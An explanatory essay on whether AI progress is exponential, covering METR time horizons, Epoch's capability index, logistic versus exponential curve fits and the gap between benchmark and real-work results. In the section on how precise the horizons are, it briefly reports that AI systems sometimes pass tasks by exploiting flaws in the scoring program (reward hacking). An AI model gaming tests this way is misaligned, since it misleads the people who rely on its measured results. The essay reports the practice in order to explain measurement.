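# Judging claims that AI progress is exponential: when extending the curve is naive, and what to do instead

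## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to judge it

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend a trend line to predict what AI will do in two years, or in ten. The line is fitted to the test results of successive AI systems, plotted against their release dates. Extending it without a model of what produces the trend is simple extrapolation. Two graphs dominate the debate, and the lines on both have risen for years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, charts the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

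People draw large conclusions from such lines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) extended several trends and forecast that AI systems would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Some heads of AI companies go further. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI believes that the singularity, the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself, has already come. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls such talk "made up", and the scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined what he is claiming. Marcus's complaint is fair, because "exponential" has come to cover at least four different claims.

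### Four claims

1. AI ability grows exponentially: it doubles again and again, and each doubling takes the same time, the doubling time.
2. AI systems will do a growing share of AI research, and progress will then become faster still.
3. AI will speed up the other sciences too, medicine above all.
4. Results that people can see, such as cures and higher incomes, will arrive at the same pace.

The claim about ability has the most data behind it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, reports that on METR's chart the length of tasks AI can complete with an 80 per cent success rate rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. That is roughly twelve doublings in six years, or one every six months. Naam accepts the figures as test results but denies that they describe real work.

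The claim about AI research rests on a loop called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. According to the theory, as Naam summarizes it in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, each generation could build a better successor, and do it faster than the last generation did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs its successor without human help, but the loop can start well before that, while people still choose the experiments.

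Ability can double on schedule without any such loop. AI companies have put large amounts of money and computing power into their models, and the progress that results needs no help from AI. Heavy use of AI in research doesn't prove that the pace has risen either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that more automation may be needed just to keep up the present pace. (Their review comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute; language models drafted most of the text and the researchers directed and checked it.) Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at the company was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR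 found most informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure, even though many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day.

Even if the loop does speed up, other sciences may lag behind. Much AI research consists of writing code and running it, and a computer can often score the result. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to compress decades of progress in biology into a few years. He may be right, but we can't conclude that from a steep curve for software. Sarma and colleagues describe a world in which ability surges inside the AI laboratories while the economy outside hardly changes for some time.

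Faster science need not bring practical results sooner. A laboratory could find promising drugs at ten times the present speed while hospitals recruited patients for trials no faster than before. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an ability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help to install itself. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one, so the user count is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals would change. In a 2023 survey cited in the RAND review, AI researchers expected a long gap between ability and deployment. Their median date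 for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

So a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. A sceptic who refutes the runaway loop has not refuted the hope for medicine, since AI that improves at a steady rate might still do a great deal for biology.

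Treating the four claims as one also inflates confidence. If a reader gives the claim about ability a probability of 80 per cent, and gives each later claim 80 per cent assuming all the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. At least one of the claims is then probably false, even though the reader finds each step likely.

### Four shapes of growth

"Exponential" also has an exact meaning, but people often use it for anything that rises steeply. The table shows how a quantity that starts at 1 grows under four different rules.

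| Shape | Rule | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 1 every year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Exponential | doubles every year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Logistic (S-curve) | almost doubles at first; ceiling of 65 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 13 | 32.5 | 52 |
| Faster than exponential | each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before | 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 10 | 29 | 415 | about 39,700 |

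Linear, exponential, logistic and faster-than-exponential growth differ in how the yearly increase depends on the current size, x. Under linear growth the increase is constant. Under exponential growth it is g·x, a fixed proportion of x. Logistic growth multiplies this by the fraction of room left below a ceiling K, which gives g·x·(1 − x/K). While x is small compared with K, that fraction is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. The proportional growth rate has fallen by half when x reaches K/2, and it approaches zero near K. Under faster-than-exponential growth the increase is g·x^(1+a), with a greater than zero, so the percentage growth rate rises as x grows.

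In the last row, the first doubling takes one year, the next 0.9 years, the next 0.81, and so on. The infinite sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … is exactly 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, and the formula reaches infinity at the end of the tenth. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No real quantity reaches infinity, so anyone who fits such a curve has to say what stops the growth, and at what level.

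Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 128 to 256, so each doubling adds the same height. The exponential row doubles once a year, which makes its line straight, and reaches 8 doublings by year 8. The logistic row reaches only 5.7 doublings by then, and its line flattens. The linear row reaches 3.2, and its line flattens much earlier. The faster-than-exponential row reaches 15.3, and its line bends upwards.

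The meaning of a straight line therefore depends on the scale of the axis. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, has a linear scale, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon goes with a gain of about five points. By that rule, steady growth in index points corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon when it is measured in hours.

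The early columns of the table matter most for judging a forecast. In year 3 the exponential is at 8 and the logistic curve at 7.2, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 8 the exponential is almost five times higher than the logistic curve, and the faster-than-exponential curve is more than 150 times higher than the exponential. In AI forecasting, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report strong disagreement over how far to expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially as the resources behind AI increase, and say that the choice can lead to vastly different predictions. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a commentary on the forecasts of November 2026, says that small changes in acceleration can move the predicted dates dramatically.

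### What bends a curve up or down

Feedback is positive when the result of growth adds to further growth. For example, a savings account that pays 5 per cent a year adds 5 dollars to a balance of 100 dollars in the first year. After ten years the balance is 163 dollars, and the same 5 per cent adds more than 8 dollars a year. The balance grows exponentially because the interest also earns interest at the same rate. If the bank raised the rate as the balance grew, the account would grow faster than exponentially. Similarly, a loop in which AI helps to build AI produces an explosion only if the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

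Growth has negative feedback when it uses up what it depends on. An epidemic starts out almost exponentially because each infected person infects others. But each infection also leaves one fewer person who can still catch the disease, and when few are left, the total number of cases levels off in an S-curve, or sigmoid. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay in defence of taking trends seriously, points out that an epidemiologist can't forecast this bend from the early case numbers alone, but can if they also know how quickly the disease spreads and how many people can catch it.

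Better AI systems speed up progress by writing code for their successors. Progress also tends to slow as researchers use up the easy improvements and the finite stock of good human-written text. One estimate in the RAND review is that language models will have used up the public supply of text between 2026 and 2032. People disagree about whether the speedup or the slowdown is stronger. Naam calculates from September 2026 data that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but he adds that he could well be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

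### Two meanings of "naive"

Critics call an extrapolation naive when someone extends a trend line without knowing what caused the trend. *The latest AI scaling graph*, published in Gary Marcus's newsletter in the spring of 2025, criticized people for "extrapolating from neatly drawn graphs". People who take the curves very seriously also use the word. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, is quoted in Mother Jones as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* calls its own estimate of less than a year for full recursive self-improvement "a naive extrapolation". Both use the word to caution that the forecast assumes nothing changes, and they leave open whether anything will.

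In the forecasting literature, by contrast, a naive forecast is a respectable baseline. It is the simplest prediction available, such as that tomorrow's temperature will be the same as today's, or that a series with a trend will grow next year at its recent average rate. Forecasters run a more sophisticated method and the naive one on the same past data, compare both with what happened next, and discard the sophisticated method if it is less accurate.

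Simple extrapolation of AI progress is naive in both senses. It ignores the causes of progress, yet it can still be hard to beat as a forecast. Every exponential must eventually flatten, but that doesn't tell us when, and a sceptic who says the curve will bend next year is making a forecast too. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that the sceptic must either provide a model of what drives AI progress or accept the default assumption that a trend of unknown cause will last about as long again as it already has.

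That demand is reasonable, but the default forecast hasn't been tested enough to justify so much trust in it. A baseline is trustworthy when it has done well many times on similar problems, and hardly any long-range AI forecasts have been scored yet. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also note that extending a trend cannot predict a break in it, whether a breakthrough or a plateau. The naive forecast is therefore a good starting point, but it is more reliable for the next year than for the next ten.

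### Where people stand, and what to check

Lifland and colleagues extend the curves. From simple extrapolations and their model of the feedback loop, they estimate that AI systems able to replace human AI researchers will arrive between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects today's language models to fall short of human-level intelligence however large they become, because he thinks they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Sarma and colleagues think there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question, and advise governments to prepare for several futures rather than bet on one date.

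Readers can test a steep curve in roughly the order of the four claims. They should first find out what the vertical axis measures, since a perfect fit to the wrong quantity is worthless. Next they can fit the rival shapes to the same points and look up how long similar trends lasted in other technologies. They can then examine the causes by asking whether money, chips and electric power can keep growing, whether the feedback from AI research grows or fades, and whether a speed-up already appears in the data. For medicine, they have to ask which parts of the work AI can shorten and compare the answer with the record of drug development. They can turn what is left into a forecast with dates and probabilities, so that somebody can score it later.

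## Find out what the curve measures

METR's chart measures a task's difficulty by the hours a person needs to complete it. Many readers mistake these hours for the time an AI system can work on its own, but the system usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

### From tasks to a time horizon

METR needed such a unit because AI systems eventually solve almost every problem in a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Scores then stop rising, and scores on a harder benchmark can't be added to the same curve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody had a benchmark easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the systems of 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines three sets of tasks. The easiest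 are single steps in software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems that take an expert eight hours. Human completion time puts them all on one scale.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. An AI system then tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally METR fits this curve to the system's successes and failures:

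p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the probability that the system completes it. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The values of h and β are chosen to best match the results. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

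With natural logarithms, the formula says that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. Take an invented system with h = 2 hours and β = 1:

| Human time for the task | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Probability of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

This system's 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. The ratio between the two horizons is 4^(1/β), so it would be larger if the curve were flatter.

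A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, and found that it always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How precise the horizons are

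METR has always had too few long tasks. The original suite had only 14 that took between one and four hours, the range in which the best systems of 2025 were improving, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change a result. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed humans on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

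The new suite changed the estimated horizons of systems that had not themselves changed. GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. Because estimates for older systems fell and those for newer ones rose, METR found that progress since 2023 looked about a fifth faster. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, moved only from 289 minutes to 320, but even with the larger suite its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 170 minutes to 729.

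To find the limit of a system's ability, METR needs tasks the system fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Since May 2026, METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

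Cheating also makes the horizon uncertain. Sometimes a system passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and can change the score. Suppose a system passes half of the four-hour tasks and a third of the eight-hour tasks, which gives a horizon of four hours when β = 1. If the reviewers reject enough of those passes to lower the rates to a third and a fifth, the horizon drops to two hours. Anyone comparing two horizons should therefore check that METR treated cheating the same way in both.

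The logistic formula probably doesn't create the exponential trend, though some critics suspect it does. The horizon lies in the middle of the range of task lengths over which a system goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing, and other falling curves put that middle in much the same place. The long-run slope is also more reliable than any single point, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, and an error of a factor of two is small by comparison. Recent changes in the slope are less certain. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, has pointed out that if the estimated times for the long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

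### What METR's own authors warn against

Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors at METR, published a list of common misreadings in January 2026. He stands by the long-run trend, but says many people overstate how precise the figures are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

One of his warnings is about the range of tasks. METR tests mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When it applied the same method to other areas, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A headline that "AI can do 12-hour tasks" leaves out the kind of task, which is the most important part of the measurement.

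The human times come from METR's contractors, who start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a newcomer two hours. Somebody who has worked on the same code for years might need far less time.

An employer also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, for instance where errors are costly and hard to spot. Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that a graph based on 50 per cent success does not address reliability at all. He would like to see results at 95 or 99 per cent. METR can't supply them, Kwa explains, because measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2 per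 cent were broken, even a perfect system would score only 98 per cent. METR reads the 80 per cent horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50 per cent one, so it isn't an independent measurement.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He relies partly on the original paper's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every METR task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. These differences matter, and Kwa adds another: AI companies train their models intensively on problems that a computer can grade, so METR's tasks resemble the training more than most work does. But Witkin overstates the case when he doubts that we can learn anything of substance from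 the chart. All the systems face the same kind of task, and a model that can do a debugging job that takes a person five hours has an ability that a model limited to five-minute jobs lacks.

### The same progress on other scales

Epoch AI builds its index, the ECI, with a formula similar to METR's. The formula gives each benchmark a difficulty and each AI system an ability, and the expected score depends on the difference between them. This lets Epoch compare systems that never took the same test. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, because adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any predicted score, so an ECI of 160 doesn't mean twice the ability of an ECI of 80.

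A single score also obscures differences between a model's skills. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an overall ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 on the mathematical benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scores 164 to Fable's 167, so someone who wants an AI system for programming would rank Fable first.

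The horizon h appears in METR's formula only as log h. If METR published log h as its score, its exponential would be a straight line on an ordinary axis, much like the ECI. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that Epoch measures a gain of 14 ECI points a year across the industry and that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4. By the rule of thumb of five ECI points per doubling, 14 points corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or tasks about seven times as long. OpenAI's pace is only about a sixth faster in points, but it corresponds to tasks nearly ten times as long each year.

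Percentages can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on one class of research tasks doubled from 23 to 46 per cent. One more doubling would bring it to 92, and another to 184. If instead the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, they multiply by about 2.9 every seven months, and the success rate rises from 46 per cent to 71, then 87, then 95. This produces an S-curve, which flattens as the score approaches 100 per cent. The system's ability might still be growing as before, so a flattening percentage is poor evidence that AI is slowing down.

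OpenAI has also published a different measure, log-perplexity, which records how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. METR's chart shows rapid growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. His explanation is that most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, which perplexity misses. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

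Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these is the right scale. To say that ability grows exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, we need a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, and AI ability has no such scale. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. "Exponential" therefore describes growth in hours, points or dollars, and whether ability itself grows exponentially has no definite answer.

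Some units are still more useful than others. Employers understand hours of human work, although Kwa warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this is the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and their horizons ranged from zero to 3,300 dollars. Humans had needed very roughly 2,500 dollars for each 1 per cent gain in speed.

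### "Roughly 5000 times more capable"

The choice of scale explains the forecast in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) that AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The paper fits a doubling time of about seven months to METR's 80 per cent horizons for 2019 to 2025 and extends the line. The arithmetic is sound. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which take a little over seven years at seven months each. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, that gives the spring of 2030.

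But the forecast is about task length. It means that by 2030 AI will complete, four times out of five, self-contained software tasks that take a newcomer about 5,000 times as long as the ones GPT-4 could manage. For every minute of GPT-4's horizon, the 2030 model would have 83 hours, or about two working weeks. That model would be a remarkable tool, but it wouldn't necessarily be 5,000 times as intelligent, earn 5,000 times as much or make 5,000 times as many discoveries. Nobody would say "5000 times more capable" if the same progress were reported on the ECI, where the five-point rule makes it a rise of about 61 points.

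The number may even be too low as a forecast of task length. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50 per cent horizon, it is nearly 700 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, though the two figures come from different task suites and the report is second-hand. O'Neill and colleagues add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

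### Benchmark tasks and real work

SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, uses automatic tests to check whether AI agents have fixed faults in real open-source software. In March 2026 METR compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that had passed the tests. A pass rate of 60 per cent could therefore mean that about 30 per cent of the solutions are usable. The agents might do better with human feedback, so the finding doesn't establish a limit on their usefulness.

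OpenAI was the first AI company to publish figures on its own research, in September 2026. Google DeepMind followed with a chart for a single period when it released its Gemini Argon model. *Research acceleration* (2026) extended OpenAI's series to October. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without human intervention. The table gives OpenAI's success rates and, below them, the horizons calculated by putting each pair of rates into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands.

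| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons are rough estimates, particularly at 80 per cent, which lies far outside the measured lengths. Still, the 50 per cent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly grew at all, because success on long tasks improved so much that the curve became flatter. A sceptic and an enthusiast could therefore each support their view by quoting a different row of the same data.

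In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that estimates derived from the ECI and METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

Naam's OpenAI figure already includes an increase to allow for failures unrelated to the agents' ability. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, and the agents' tools sometimes break. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 85 per cent of the time, and its 80 per cent horizon could be very short. He says the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

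The 33-fold gap is in task length, and on a flat curve small changes in success rate produce large changes in length. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is almost nine hours, so the benchmark-based estimate predicts that agents will finish 80 per cent of nine-hour tasks alone. The rough curve for October gives about 29 per cent, which is much worse than predicted but not 33 times worse.

Part of the gap may also come from how people estimate task times. Naam notes that an expert in a field might finish a METR task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own code, and the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, had expected some gap of this kind, though Naam finds the original scenario more than 100 times too high.

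The gap matters more for forecasts if it keeps growing. A constant 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of five doublings, which is less than two years if each takes four months. A widening gap would mean that benchmark trends overstate the speed of progress as well as its level. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart as a reason to doubt extrapolations from these trends. But seven months of data from one company are weak evidence either way, and OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

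That caution is important because success varies so much with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor the training of a model, but in only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers split their requests equally between these two jobs, the average would be 52 per cent. If they moved to 70 per cent monitoring, it would rise to 63 per cent without any improvement in the agents. A change in the mix could also hide improvement, since people who trust their agents more may give them harder problems. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports that assignments that appear complete can need substantial human correction.

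METR has started to test the messier kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

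In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's own index, but none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

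## Fit several curves to the same data

People usually forecast METR's time horizon by drawing a straight line through the points on a logarithmic chart and extending it. Other curves fit the same points almost as well, and some of them level off.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

A logistic curve with ceiling L, growth rate k and midpoint m has the formula

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Long before the midpoint, t − m is a large negative number. The term e^(−k(t − m)) is then much bigger than 1, and dropping the 1 changes almost nothing:

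f(t) ≈ L·e^(k(t − m)) = (L·e^(−km))·e^(kt)

This is an exponential with growth rate k, in which the ceiling L and the midpoint m appear only in the product L·e^(−km). Early data can determine that product, but infinitely many pairs of L and m give the same one. For example, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve unchanged.

Dividing the S-curve's exact formula by its exponential approximation gives 1 − f/L, so the S-curve's shortfall from the exponential equals the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. The shortfall is 10 per cent at a tenth of the ceiling and 50 per cent at the midpoint. The lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 47 per cent below the estimate, and a single measurement that rough would barely reveal a bend even at the midpoint. Averaging over many models helps, but only the models near the bend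 provide much information about it.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, and when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The algebra supports the second reason. The first is weaker than it sounds, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling wouldn't show a slowdown yet either. A straight line on METR's chart is therefore evidence only against a nearby ceiling.

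Epidemiologists faced the same problem in 2020. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of Covid-19 to Spain's daily case numbers up to 29 March, about two weeks into the lockdown. The model reproduced the past well, but parameter values that fitted the data gave nearly opposite forecasts, with the 95 per cent interval stretching from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The model gave only a 26 per cent chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic to a peak. The epidemic peaked around 18 April, possibly because Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

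Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated artificial case numbers from their own equations, without errors or gaps, and fitted only the growing phase. The possible futures still varied widely, and adding more days did not always narrow them. This qualifies the claim in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that a forecaster who understands how a disease spreads can foresee the bend in the curve. Castro and colleagues knew the mechanism because they had written it, but they would also have needed precise values for its parameters from a source other than the early cases.

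In their model, the curve can also bend without leveling off. A lockdown always bends the curve, but if it is too weak, growth becomes exponential again with a longer doubling time. AI progress could likewise slow from doubling every four months to doubling every seven without being near any ceiling.

### A plateau that did not arrive on time

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a curve with a plateau fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50 per cent horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing. METR had fitted a logistic curve to earlier data and put the midpoint far in the future.

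Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams weight errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in raw minutes. The table compares a small miss on the newest model in their data with a large miss on GPT-4, using METR's estimates at the time.

| | Horizon | Size of the miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
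|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 10% too high | about 300 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | twice too high | about 29 | 0.48 |

The small miss counts ten times as much as the large one when errors are measured in minutes, but the large miss counts about fifty times as much when they are measured in logarithms. A fit in minutes therefore depends little on models from before late 2024 and mostly on the eight later ones, released over 14 months. Their horizons grew by a roughly constant number of minutes per month. An S-curve is closest to a straight line around its midpoint, so the fit put the midpoint within those 14 months.

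Whether to fit on a linear or a logarithmic scale depends on the errors in the data. METR's errors are proportional, so a logarithmic scale is more suitable. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, ran from 81 to 411 minutes, a little over a factor of two in each direction. Castro and colleagues also fitted their case numbers on a logarithmic scale, because a linear scale would have given later dates too much weight.

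The logistic curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is unfair. Only the logistic curve was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, and it has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two.

Their second model has a more interesting idea behind it. It splits a system's ability into a base, which improves with larger models and more data, and reasoning, which comes from training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The horizon is

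h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

where b and r are S-curves in time, r is zero for models without reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The second date lies more than six months after the last model in the data, so it is just the kind of quantity that early data determine badly.

Ge and colleagues then prove a theorem about the product of n logistic S-curves of equal steepness, with midpoints at α, 2α, …, nα, where α is at least 2. Until time zero, the product stays within a factor of five of a pure exponential with growth rate n. From then until the last midpoint, its growth rate falls roughly as n − x/α, where x is the time. After the last midpoint, the product stays above a quarter of its ceiling.

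When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If three young technologies each double a system's ability once a year, together they double it every four months. The doubling time rises to six months when the oldest technology matures and to twelve when the second does. Growth stops when the third matures. Someone with noisy data could draw a straight line through most of that history on a log scale and not see the end coming. On this view, METR's trend continues only if researchers keep finding new technologies that multiply ability. Ge and colleagues say that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade but that nothing guarantees the next one.

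The theorem describes AI imperfectly, because growth in a product of such curves can only slow down, whereas METR's doubling times have shortened. The fitted model can speed up, because reasoning contributes nothing before o1-preview and then begins to grow. But neither the theorem nor the fit is evidence of a plateau in the data, since any finite product of S-curves must level off. Ge and colleagues say that their model has this built in.

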